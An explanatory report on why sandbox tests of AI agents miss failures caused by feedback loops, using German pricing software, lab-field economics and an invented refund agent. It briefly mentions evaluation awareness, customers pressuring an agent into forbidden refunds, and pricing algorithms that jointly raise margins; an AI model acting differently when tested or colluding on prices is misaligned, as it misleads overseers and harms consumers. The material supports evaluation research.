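# Why sandbox evaluations of AI agents miss failures that arise from environment coupling

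## What a sandbox test holds fixed

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task in steps. It takes in information, acts (sends a message, edits a file, sets a price), takes in the result and acts again. Before companies release an agent, they commonly test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they reset between runs and where the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. They use the results to try to predict how the agent will behave in its target environment, the setting where it will be deployed.

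That prediction can fail even when the test cases are realistic. In deployment, people, other software and other agents respond to what the agent does, and their responses become part of the situation it faces next. A sandbox leaves out most of those responses. Economists have measured how much such an omission can matter for a simpler automatic decision-maker, the software that sets petrol prices.

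### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations around the middle of 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied its effect on margins using price records for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. In postcodes with exactly two stations, the average margin in the market did not measurably change when only one station adopted the software, but it rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both did.

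Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the economists inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week of the sharpest break with the earlier pattern, and they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters. More than half of the break dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the trade press reported the software's arrival, which is some evidence that the method detected adoption.

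Adopters are not a random sample, though, and a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts but affects its margin only through adoption. Theirs was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. Headquarters can encourage adoption with training and subsidies, and presumably doesn't base those decisions on conditions at a single station. A ten-point rise in that share was associated with a rise of about 6.5 points in a station's own probability of adopting. For two-station markets, they multiplied the two brands' shares to predict whether both stations would adopt, and built a corresponding term to predict whether exactly one would.

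The size of the effect is uncertain. Only about a hundred of the two-station markets ended up with two adopters, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The headline figure has varied, as one would expect from such an imprecise estimate. The abstract of Assad's working paper gives 28%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper, gives almost 40% for markets of two or three stations, using a revised set of markers. The Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Ershov, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for the same kind of market. The pattern has been more consistent. In the *Journal of Political Economy* version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues again found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted. There is still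 some doubt about whether adoption was inferred correctly, because a software firm that the trade press had described as selling in Germany told the economists it had never been active there.

If a petrol company had first tried the software at one station, with real customers and a real rival across the road, even a careful trial would have found no effect on these estimates, because the rival still set prices in the old way. The effect appeared only when both stations used such software and each program could respond to the other. The chance that one station would cut its price within five minutes of a cut by the other then rose by 18 percentage points, and the more expensive station almost stopped undercutting the cheaper one. (Two stations with the same supplier might also make the same choices, which is a matter for testing agents among other agents.) Even a trial at both stations could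 have missed the change if it was too short. Margins did not clearly change in the first six months, and most of the rise came after a year.

### Coupling, loops and two kinds of test

Environment coupling means that an agent's actions affect its later inputs, because people, systems or other agents respond to them. A feedback loop is one path by which the effects of an action return to the agent as input. In one loop at the petrol station, the program cuts its price, the rival's program sets a new price in response, and the first program reads that price a few minutes later. Another loop runs through drivers, who compare prices on their phones and buy elsewhere. One agent can have many such loops, running at very different speeds.

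In an open-loop test, the tester scores the agent on recorded situations that its actions cannot change. For example, the tester could give a pricing program a rival's prices from last year and see what it would have charged. The recorded prices stay the same whatever the program charges, so the test leaves out the rival's response. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions determine what it encounters next. The tester could do this by simulating a rival that reacts to the program's prices.

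A sandbox can be open-loop or closed-loop. Many sandboxes for language-model agents are closed-loop within a single run. If the agent deletes a file, for example, the file is missing for the remaining steps. But resetting the sandbox between runs breaks every feedback loop that takes longer than one run to complete, and no sandbox contains a loop through something the tester did not build. The label "closed-loop" therefore leaves out important information, namely which loops the tester closed and for how long.

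The manifesto *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can no longer analyse safety mainly at the level of the isolated model. It separates the risks of one agent's coupling with its tools, memory and surroundings from the risks of agents influencing one another, and focuses on the latter. In this report, environment coupling includes both, because other agents also respond to what the agent under test does.

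### An invented refund agent

It helps to have an example simple enough to calculate with. Imagine an online shop whose agent answers refund requests by chat. The shop's policy lays down which purchases qualify, and the agent fails when it grants a refund that the policy forbids. When customers accept its first answer, it breaks policy in 1% of cases. When they press (argue, ask again, plead hardship) it breaks policy in 8%. In the sandbox a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, presses in 5% of conversations. The measured failure rate is therefore

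0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.95% + 0.40% = 1.35%.

Pressing customers make up one conversation in twenty and account for about 30% of the failures.

The 1% and the 8% are properties of the agent, but the 5% is a setting in the simulator. Someone at the shop chose it, perhaps from old chat logs or perhaps by keeping the simulator's default behavior. Running more tests would measure the sandbox rate more precisely, to within about a quarter of a percentage point either way after 10,000 conversations and a few hundredths after a million, but that would still be the rate for a world in which 5% of customers press.

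Real customers may differ from that world in two ways that need different remedies. First, they may press more often than the simulator does simply because their own money is at stake, and they would have pressed just as hard against a human clerk or last year's software. The shop can correct much of this input mismatch before release by studying its customers and reweighting the results. That calculation appears later, with the discussion of carrying a result to deployment.

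The other difference appears only after release. A customer who presses for a forbidden refund and gets it learns that pressing works, will press again next time, and may post the trick on a forum. The share of customers who press now depends on the agent's own record. Logs from before the release cannot capture this effect, because those customers were responding to something else. Any difference between the test and deployment is coupling to the extent that customers would have behaved differently with another agent in the same job, and the rest is mismatch.

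Customers are only one route by which the agent's actions can affect its later work. The agent may also write notes in customer files that it later reads as precedent, and the staff who check its decisions may look less closely after a month with few problems.

### Why testers isolate agents

Safety and repeatability are good reasons to cut these loops. Testers should first run an agent that might issue refunds at random or wipe a customer database where it can't affect real money or customers. They also have to provoke an agent to see its worst behaviour, which they can hardly do with the public. A resettable environment lets them run the same case a hundred times to learn how often the agent fails, then change one thing and run it a hundred times more. They can't reset a live shop to repeat a test under the same conditions.

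Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a difference in agents' scores can be attributed to their models only if the models are tested under fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. An agent's score depends on its prompts, memory, tools and computing budget as well as on the underlying model. Even identical models can give different outputs when different software runs them, and in a task of many steps one small divergence can change every action that follows. If the environment also varies, a tester who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model or the environment caused it. BrowseComp, a web-search test, has this problem because it relies on the live web. Its successor, BrowseComp-Plus, uses a fixed collection of documents instead.

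A sandbox test can compare models in a shared set-up, but its score is not meant to forecast performance in deployment. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same set-up, the scores support a comparison of the models in that set-up. If each model runs inside its own separately tuned agent, the same scores compare the complete agents. That comparison is also valid, but it doesn't show which model is better, just as a faster Formula 1 lap doesn't show which car has the better engine. A test of complete agents may keep live conditions, such as the open web, but its result still holds only for the conditions of the test. Zhu and colleagues use the term robustness for whether a result would survive a change of conditions, and they would test it by varying the conditions according to a plan declared in advance.

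This seems right, and it answers the complaint that every controlled test is a field trial done badly. But the scheme has no obvious place for coupling. It sorts outside conditions into those the tester holds fixed or matches and those the tester varies on purpose. Customers who learn from the agent fit neither group, because the agent itself changes their behavior. The shop could test its refund agent with 5%, 10% and 20% of customers pressing, find the results tolerable at each level, and still not know which level the agent would cause.

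An isolated environment can still respond to the agent. Pierucci and colleagues propose producing collective risks in controlled multi-agent experiments and then comparing the results with data from deployed systems. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before release and flag any that punish a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. Such a test adds the missing feedback loop to the sandbox, but testers must know which loop to build and give the program time to learn. In the German two-adopter markets, the increase in quick matching of price cuts was about 6 percentage points in the first six months and 23 after a year.

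### Four claims a test may support

People draw at least four different conclusions from the same table of scores, and a missing feedback loop matters more for some of them than for others.

The most modest use of a sandbox test is to rank agents. Sandboxes suit this purpose because a loop that affects both agents alike may not change their order. But the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose the shop also tests a second agent that breaks policy in 2% of cases whether or not the customer presses. The first agent ranks higher in the sandbox, where it breaks policy in 1.35% of cases. But customers gain a good deal by pressing the first agent and nothing by pressing the second. Once more than one in seven of the first agent's customers press, it breaks policy more often than the second.

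A claim about direction is that failures will become more or less common after release or after a change to the agent. Supporting it requires knowing whether each feedback loop increases or reduces failures. Customers who learn to pressure the refund agent increase its failures, while staff who spot bad refunds and tighten its instructions reduce them. When both happen, one also needs at least a rough idea of which effect is stronger.

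The shop needs much more information to claim a rate, for example that the agent will break policy in 1.35% of conversations. It needs the correct starting mix of customers, the correct failure rate for each kind, and the strength of every loop that later shifts the mix. Managers tend to ask for this rate, but it is the result a sandbox is least able to provide when the coupling is strong and the tester has left it out.

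The strongest claim someone can make from a sandbox test is that a failure will never occur. Even without coupling, a clean record is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 independent runs without a failure about one time in twenty. With coupling, the agent may also help create situations that no run contained. A trial at one petrol station in Germany would have suggested that pricing software does not raise margins, and that conclusion would have held until the station across the road bought the software too. It is much easier to show that a failure can occur, since one forbidden refund in a sandbox is enough to show that the agent can grant one.

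## How often laboratory results have held in the field

Before working out which feedback loops a sandbox leaves out, an evaluator needs a rough idea of how often the results of controlled tests hold elsewhere. Few people have checked sandbox results against deployment. Economists have more evidence, because they have argued since the mid-2000s over whether behaviour in laboratory games predicts behaviour in markets and workplaces. Their evidence is about people, and parts of it do not apply to software.

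### Why the same person may act differently outside

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, began the argument with a simple model. A person chooses the action *a* that gives the highest total, U, of two payoffs:

U = W(a, v) + M(a, v, n, s).

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, which matters more as the stakes *v* rise. M is the moral payoff, either the discomfort of doing something the person thinks wrong or the satisfaction of doing right. M also depends on the stakes, since greater harm to others weighs more heavily, as well as on the social norm against the action, *n*, and how closely others scrutinise it, *s*.

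Suppose a trading-card dealer can save $10 (all figures here are invented) by handing over a worse card than the buyer paid for. To the dealer, cheating feels like losing $6 when nobody is watching and $15 when an experimenter is taking notes. The dealer is then honest in the laboratory, where cheating would be a net loss of $5, and cheats at a card show, where it is a net gain of $4. If the saving were $50 and the felt losses stayed the same, the dealer would cheat in both places, and the laboratory result would hold in the field. But the felt loss may also rise with the stakes, so the model alone doesn't show how much the stakes matter.

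Levitt and List use the model to organise the ways laboratories differ from most other places. Much of their evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much of it to give a stranger.

- **Scrutiny.** In one experiment 46% of players gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, and 16% did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Later experiments cast some doubt on this result.
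- **Stakes.** Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of it in one study. Another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.
- **Context.** People bring norms with them that the experimenter doesn't control. The Orma of Kenya recognised a game about contributing to a common fund as their own custom of collecting for a school or road, and gave generously.
- **Choices and time.** Gifts shrink when the rules also let the player take money from the stranger. In a real job, workers who got an unexpected pay rise worked harder for a few hours and then no harder than anyone else.
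- **Self-selection.** Volunteers for experiments may differ from the people who trade in a given market.

List's own experiment with sports-card dealers (2006) came closest to changing only the scrutiny that participants were under. A buyer offered a price, and the dealer chose how good a card to hand over. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers with the same instructions to dealers on the floor of a card show, who did not know they were being studied. There, the price offered had almost no relation to the card's quality, unless the dealer expected repeat business and the buyer could have the card graded by an independent expert.

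Local dealers, the exception, gave good quality for good prices in both settings, but at the show they had a reputation to protect. A feedback loop through later customers kept them honest there. An evaluator who saw only that the laboratory and field results agreed would not have known that the agreement depended on that loop.

### The case for the laboratory

Camerer (2011) answered Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. He distinguished a policy view, that experiments should forecast what will happen in a target setting, from a scientific view, that they should uncover general principles. On the scientific view, he wrote, whether laboratory results generalise to the field is "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting" (quoted in Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015, *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*). He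 added that nearly every feature Levitt and List criticised is optional. An experimenter can recruit professionals, raise the stakes or describe the task in familiar terms, and only open observation is hard to avoid. Field results are also hard to generalise, because field settings differ from one another, as a card show does from a labour market.

Camerer also reanalysed the card data. Among out-of-town dealers, who were least concerned with reputation, he found no statistically reliable difference between laboratory and field in how strongly quality rose with price. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, replied that he had discarded much of the data and used unusual tests, and that these choices had moved some results from significant to marginally significant. The dispute is about how strongly quality rose with price. Neither side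 disputes that dealers delivered lower quality at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices, so the laboratory results overstated quality in the field.

In *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, Falk and Heckman (2009) disputed the idea that field data are more real than laboratory data. They write an outcome as a function of all its causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N). An experiment changes X₁ and holds the other causes fixed. Unless X₁ contributes to Y separately from the other causes, the size of its effect depends on the values at which they are held. Those values differ between a laboratory and a card show. Someone interested in a third set of values has no general reason to prefer either setting, and needs a model to predict the effect from both.

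Falk and Heckman also answered the specific complaints. They point out that most of what economists know about the effect of stakes comes from laboratories, and that workers in one laboratory game still repaid generous wages with extra effort when they stood to earn three months' income. Experimenters can also vary anonymity to measure the effect of scrutiny, and record participants' backgrounds to study who volunteers. This is a strong reply, and List (2026) now makes much of the same case in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*. He cites a laboratory experiment that produced the selfishness critics expected to find only in the field. Over 95% of players gave nothing when they had earned the money first and acted in full anonymity.

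Al-Ubaydli and List accept Falk and Heckman's algebra but argue that separability is necessary only for a result that is supposed to hold everywhere. A result can carry over to a nearby setting as long as effects change smoothly as conditions change. The useful question is then how near the test is to the target, which an evaluator can at least begin to answer.

Kessler and Vesterlund also set a less demanding standard, since most experimenters want to know the direction of an effect and few expect its size to carry over. The direction holds in the field if increasing X₁ always moves Y the same way and no difference in the other causes reverses the effect. They note that Levitt and List largely agree, which makes the dispute narrower than its tone suggests.

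All of this reasoning treats the other causes as fixed, if perhaps at the wrong values. With environment coupling, changing X₁ changes them:

total effect = effect with the other causes held fixed + effect of the changes that X₁ brings about in them.

A sandbox measures the first term, but the second can be larger. Suppose the shop with the refund agent rewrites it to invite customers to explain their case. The agent's failure rate falls from 8% to 6% when customers press it and stays at 1% when they don't. In the sandbox, where 5% of customers press, the overall rate falls from 1.35% to 1.25%. After release, the invitation encourages argument, and 15% of customers press the new version, compared with 5% for the old one. The overall rate is now 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% = 1.75%. The change therefore raised the failure rate, although the sandbox showed a fall and measured the agent accurately.

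### What direct comparisons found

According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student term paper critical of Camerer's reply, Camerer found six studies that closely matched laboratory and field conditions, only one of which gave conclusive evidence of a difference. Of the looser comparisons, more than 20 agreed well and two disagreed badly. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* objects that Camerer required strong evidence before counting a result as a disagreement. He dismissed one study in which cheating was more common in the field because the published version reported no significance test. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is also much weaker evidence of agreement than showing that two results are the same.

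Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, list earlier studies that observed the same people in a game and in the field. Of the 26 they sort by result, seven found a correlation, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. Most had compared one game with one behaviour, so chance findings could easily be published. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore ran a broader test on 363 people at the London School of Economics.

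Participants came in on three days of one week. On the first day they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity. On the second they played seven games of giving, trust and cooperation for real money. On the third they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and on the way out met a research assistant, who asked for help with some boxes, for the loan of a phone, or for a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Participants did not know that the request was part of the study.

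Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. About two-thirds of the correlations among the game decisions themselves were significant, so the games measured something stable, but it did not show up in behaviour outside them.

The study is less conclusive than that tally sounds. Each participant met only one field situation, so the groups ranged from 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually have missed weaker links. For the boxes, 88% of people said yes, which left little variation to predict. Pooling the three requests for money gives 180 people. For the decisions that everyone made, that is enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 about three times in four, and no significant correlation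 appeared there either. A strong general link between these games and these kinds of helping is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

Herbst and Mas (2015) found much better agreement between laboratory and field results in *Peer Effects on Worker Output in the Laboratory Generalize to the Field*. They gathered 34 studies of how a worker's output changes when a co-worker becomes more productive. Eleven were from laboratories and 23 from workplaces and other natural settings. On average, the worker's output rose by 0.12 units for each extra unit the co-worker produced. The laboratory and field averages differed by only 0.04, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

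The laboratory results that Herbst and Mas examined probably held better in the field than the game results for two reasons. First, the laboratory task was work alongside other workers, so it had the main features of the workplace, including the people whose response mattered. Second, Herbst and Mas compared average effects, which can carry over even when the ranking of individuals does not. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested the ranking, asking whether the people who give most in a game also give most outside it.

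Even here, laboratory and field results agree only on average, across many studies. Herbst and Mas estimated that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the average effect. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, between a fifth and a quarter of settings would have an effect in the opposite direction from the average. An evaluator usually has one test and one target setting, so this variation does not average out.

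This record is also limited as evidence about coupling. List splits the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in an operating market into four parts, due to population, environment, scrutiny and the decision to take part. The split assumes that treating one person does not change another's outcome. Researchers can ensure this in a laboratory by keeping people in separate cubicles, but in a market "customers compare prices, drivers share information, donors talk to one another". Most lab-field comparisons are therefore evidence about mismatch, and any effect of coupling would be additional.

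### Results that shrank at scale

Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, which design nudges for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials.

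DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the researchers' results and the agencies' to selective publication. Small trials give erratic results, and journals prefer the striking ones, so the published average is too high. Differences in the kind of nudge account for most of the remainder. The estimate does not require the public to have responded differently to nudges because there were more of them.

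Agent developers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of the refund agent on 1,000 conversations each, and all of them have a true sandbox failure rate of 1.35%. On average, the best of the twenty will show a rate of about 0.7%, just by luck. Testing that version again on new conversations removes this error and takes little extra work.

Earlier trials run by charities had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short, renewable contracts. The Kenyan government then planned to hire 18,000 of them. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, randomly assigned schools to receive such a teacher through the charity World Vision, through the government, or not at all. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, but the effect in the government's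 schools was indistinguishable from zero.

Because schools were randomly assigned, differences between pupils or regions cannot explain the contrast. Part of the cause was implementation, since the ministry was slower to pay its teachers. The other part was the environment's response. The teachers' union fought the national programme, and the government eventually agreed to give contract teachers permanent jobs, which removed the threat of non-renewal that was meant to motivate them. The experiment does not cleanly separate the two causes. But a union has little reason to fight a small charity trial, so even a well-run one would not have provoked this reaction. Similarly, job placement help in France benefited some jobseekers partly at the expense of others.

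### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Each of the differences has a counterpart in agent testing, though the remedy is sometimes easier.

| Laboratory and field | Sandbox and deployment | What a tester can try |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested | Run the same agent with and without signs of a test |
| Stakes | Simulated customers lose nothing when the agent refuses them | Pay human testers for every refund they obtain |
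| Norms and context | Real users bring habits and expectations that the test script lacks | Rewrite the cases in several styles |
| Restricted choices | The sandbox offers fewer tools and ways out | Add those available in deployment |
| Short duration | A reset ends every run | Chain runs together without a reset |
| Self-selection | Some kinds of people use the agent more than others | Compare test users with the real customer base |

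The model's general argument, that behaviour depends on conditions which differ between the two settings in known directions, carries over to AI agents, but its moral and wealth payoffs don't. A refund agent has no money of its own and may have nothing inside it that corresponds to M or W. The model still applies as written to the customers chatting with the agent, because they do have money at stake.

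The largest difference between testing people and testing agents is that a tester can copy an agent and run it again. List could not put the same dealer, with the same memory of the morning, both in the laboratory and on the show floor. An evaluator can come close with an agent by starting two copies from the same state and changing one detail. Exact repetition also requires the same software and settings, as Zhu and colleagues' account of small divergences implies. The agent also doesn't decide whether to volunteer. If the shop deploys the version it tested, the same agent is in both the sandbox and the field, so two of List's four gaps, population and participation, disappear on the agent's side.

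A sandbox can run a copy of the agent, but it can't copy the customers, unions and competitors who respond to the agent in the field, and the feedback loops missing from the sandbox run through them. Copying also creates a problem that economists rarely have. Copies of one agent share their weaknesses, so a customer who finds wording that works on one can use it on all of them, whereas a trick that works on one card dealer may fail on the next because dealers differ in temperament. This gives people more reason to learn such tricks and share them, so coupling may well be stronger around agents than around the people in these economic studies.

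### What to expect by default

To rank agents, an evaluator should first check how closely the test resembles the job. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result gives reason not to choose a refund agent by its score on abstract puzzles about honesty. If the test consists of refund conversations and one agent leads by a wide margin, the evaluator can reasonably expect the order to hold in the field, unless customers have more to gain by adapting to one agent than to the other. A narrow lead is only weak evidence of which agent will do better.

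We can be moderately confident that an effect found in the laboratory will have the same direction in the field. Camerer's tally suggests that the two usually agree, and the spread in Herbst and Mas's data suggests that they do so in somewhat more than three-quarters of cases. For a realistic test, three to one in favour is a reasonable starting estimate. The odds should move towards even when someone affected by the agent has both a reason and the means to push back, as the Kenyan union had.

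An evaluator should expect a failure rate measured in a sandbox to be wrong in the field, and should at least widen the interval around it. List cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues in which allowing for differences in population, design and analysis roughly doubled the standard errors. For the refund agent, tested on 10,000 conversations, doubling would widen the margin of error from about a quarter of a percentage point to about half a point. Even that margin is too narrow, because more runs do not reduce the variation between test designs, and the doubling does not account for environment coupling. Developers pick agents that score well, which makes the measured failure rate too low, so evaluators should not expect failure rates to shrink in deployment as the benefits of nudges did.

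The economists' record does not support claims that a failure will never occur. Levitt and List granted that laboratories reveal mechanisms that might be at work elsewhere, so a failure seen in a sandbox is worth taking seriously. But a failure that depends on other people's reactions may be absent from every run because those people were not there. A claim that such a failure will never occur should be disbelieved by default until someone has identified who could react and tested what happens when they do.

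## Deciding whether a sandbox result can be carried to deployment

The record of laboratory and field experiments gives an evaluator starting odds that a sandbox result will hold in deployment, but those odds are a poor guide to one agent in one job. Falk and Heckman concluded that predicting an effect in a new setting requires a model of its causes. Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) sets out what such a model must contain. It covers transportability, the question of whether a causal result from one setting can validly be applied to another and what data from the second setting this requires.

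They complain that the older literature lists "threats", the things that may go wrong when a result is carried to a new setting, but rarely states assumptions that would justify carrying it. Explicit assumptions invite criticism, they argue, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Writing on AI tests shares this habit to some extent. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for describing such environments, warns that a sandbox cannot support deployment claims beyond the conditions its builders modelled and measured. That is true, but someone who has to approve a refund agent makes such a claim anyway and needs to know what would justify it.

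In Pearl and Bareinboim's procedure, an evaluator draws a diagram of what causes what, marks each mechanism that may differ between the sandbox and deployment, and checks whether the quantity of interest can be calculated from only sandbox experiments and observations of deployment.

### Acting and observing

For the refund agent, let X be the agent the shop uses, Z whether the customer presses, and Y whether the agent breaks the refund policy. A structural model gives each variable an equation:

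x = f_X(u_X)

z = f_Z(x, u_Z)

y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)

The *u* terms stand for everything outside the model, such as the customer's mood. The causal diagram has an arrow from each input to the variable it helps determine, here X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

The do-operator represents an action. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of a breach if the shop installs agent x for everybody, whereas P(y | x) is the breach rate in the conversations that agent x happened to handle.

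These can be very different. Suppose the shop runs its agent alongside a stricter one, which breaks policy in 1% of calm conversations and 4% of those where the customer presses. Staff send awkward customers to the strict agent, so 60% of its customers press, compared with 5% of the other agent's. In the logs, the breach rate will be 2.8% for the strict agent and 1.35% for the lax one, although the strict agent would break policy less often with the same customers. In a sandbox, the tester decides which agent handles which case, so this distortion disappears. A sandbox therefore measures P(y | do(x)), but under the sandbox's conditions.

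### Marking what may differ

An asterisk denotes the target environment, so the shop wants P\*(y | do(x)). A selection diagram is the causal diagram with an extra node, S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two environments. The refund diagram needs an arrow from S to Z, because the simulator presses in a fixed share of conversations whatever the agent does, while real customers decide for themselves whether to press. An evaluator who draws no arrow from S to Y is claiming that the agent treats a pressing customer exactly as it treats a pressing simulator.

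An evaluator can carry a sandbox result to deployment mainly because of the unmarked variables, each of which stands for a mechanism that the sandbox and deployment share. If every variable is marked, the sandbox doesn't help, and the evaluator has to learn the effect from deployment alone.

S is a variable that takes one value in the sandbox and another, s\*, in the target, so P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*). The do-calculus, a set of three rules for adding and removing terms in such expressions, may let the evaluator rewrite this so that no single term contains both S and "do". Terms without S are the same in both settings, so the evaluator can estimate them in the sandbox. Terms without "do" are ordinary frequencies, observable in the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds such a formula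 whenever one exists. If it finds none, more of the same data won't help, and the evaluator needs either a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

### Three ways to carry a result

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the basic cases with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York. In the easiest case the result carries over unchanged:

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

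This requires that no open path leads from S to Y once the experimenter has set X. In their example, language skills differ between the two cities only because New Yorkers acquire them younger. The cities have the same age distribution, and language skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, so the difference can be ignored. The shop might find that real messages are shorter than simulated ones. If that is only because people type on phones, and the agent treats short and long messages alike, the sandbox rate still applies in deployment.

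But suppose language skills differ because New Yorkers are older, and older people respond differently to the treatment. Since nobody measured age, the data on skill, treatment and outcome could look exactly the same as before, but this time the result needs an adjustment. Short messages might likewise come from irritated customers who are about to press the agent. An evaluator can compare sandbox and real transcripts thoroughly and still not know which differences matter, because that depends on what caused them.

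The adjustment comes from averaging over the cases z:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The first line is always true. The second replaces a target quantity with a sandbox one, which is valid if S has no open path to Y once X and Z are known. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a Z S-admissible. The last line also requires that the agent not affect Z, just as a treatment does not affect a patient's age. The result reweights the sandbox rates by the target's mix of cases.

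This is the calculation that corrects an input mismatch. If the shop's records show that 20% of customers pressed its human clerks, and the same people would press any agent just as often, the predicted breach rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%.

When the agent does affect Z, the derivation has to stop a line earlier. The weight is then P\*(z | do(x)), the share of real customers who would press if the shop installed this agent. If nothing influences both which agent a customer gets and whether the customer presses, that share equals the one the shop would observe among customers who dealt with agent x, and

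P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x).

Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a marker, such as cholesterol, that lies between a drug and heart disease. Suppose a trial shows that the marker predicts disease. Manufacturers then start selling products that lower it, and the marker no longer responds to the drug as it did in the trial. If the relation between the marker and disease still holds, researchers can keep it and only need to measure how the marker now responds to the drug.

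### Why coupling usually needs the customers' response

With environment coupling, the variable that differs between sandbox and deployment is usually one the agent affects, so the formula that weights by response is the one that normally applies. If 40% of real customers come to press the refund agent, its breach rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 0.6% + 3.2% = 3.8%,

compared with 1.35% in the sandbox. Reweighting by the clerks' records would also have given too low a figure, 2.4%.

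No sandbox can supply the 40%, because it depends on how the public reacts to this particular agent. The shop can't observe it before release, since P\*(z | x) describes real customers who have already dealt with agent x. After a partial release, the shop could count how many people press, which is easier than auditing every refund. It should choose at random who gets the agent, because starting with loyal customers who rarely argue would make the observed share too low.

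Part of the response may be predictable earlier. Suppose the agent affects pressing only through W, the tone of its first refusal. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for chains of this kind:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P\*(z | w).

The sandbox shows how often the agent takes each tone, and the shop's old records show how customers react to each. If 10% of customers press after a firm refusal and 40% after an apologetic one, and the new agent is apologetic half the time, then 25% will press and the breach rate will be 2.75%. This estimate assumes that the agent's two breach rates don't depend on its tone, and that clerks did not apologise more to customers who already looked likely to argue. It also covers only customers' immediate reactions, not what they will learn from months of dealing with the new agent.

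### What the sandbox still establishes

Even without the missing share, the two conditional rates put limits on the overall breach rate. It equals 1% plus seven percentage points times the share of people who press, so it must lie between 1% and 8%. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) sensibly propose asking whether the action would be justified throughout the range. A shop that can accept an 8% breach rate can release the agent without knowing how many people will press. If its limit is 3%, it needs to know only whether the share will stay below about 29%, which is much easier to judge than the exact figure.

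The bounds depend on the 1% and the 8% being right for real customers, and this can fail quietly. Imagine that some customers know consumer law well, which makes them both readier to press and better at it. At first they are most of the people who press. As pressing spreads, ordinary customers join in and the average attempt gets weaker. If experts succeed 8% of the time and newcomers 3%, and the 40% who press include only 5% who are experts, the breach rate is

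0.6 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% + 0.35 × 3% = 2.05%.

The shop can deal with this by testing expert and ordinary pressing separately and finding out how common each is. If it cannot tell them apart, pressing is no longer S-admissible and the sandbox's 8% does not carry over to deployment.

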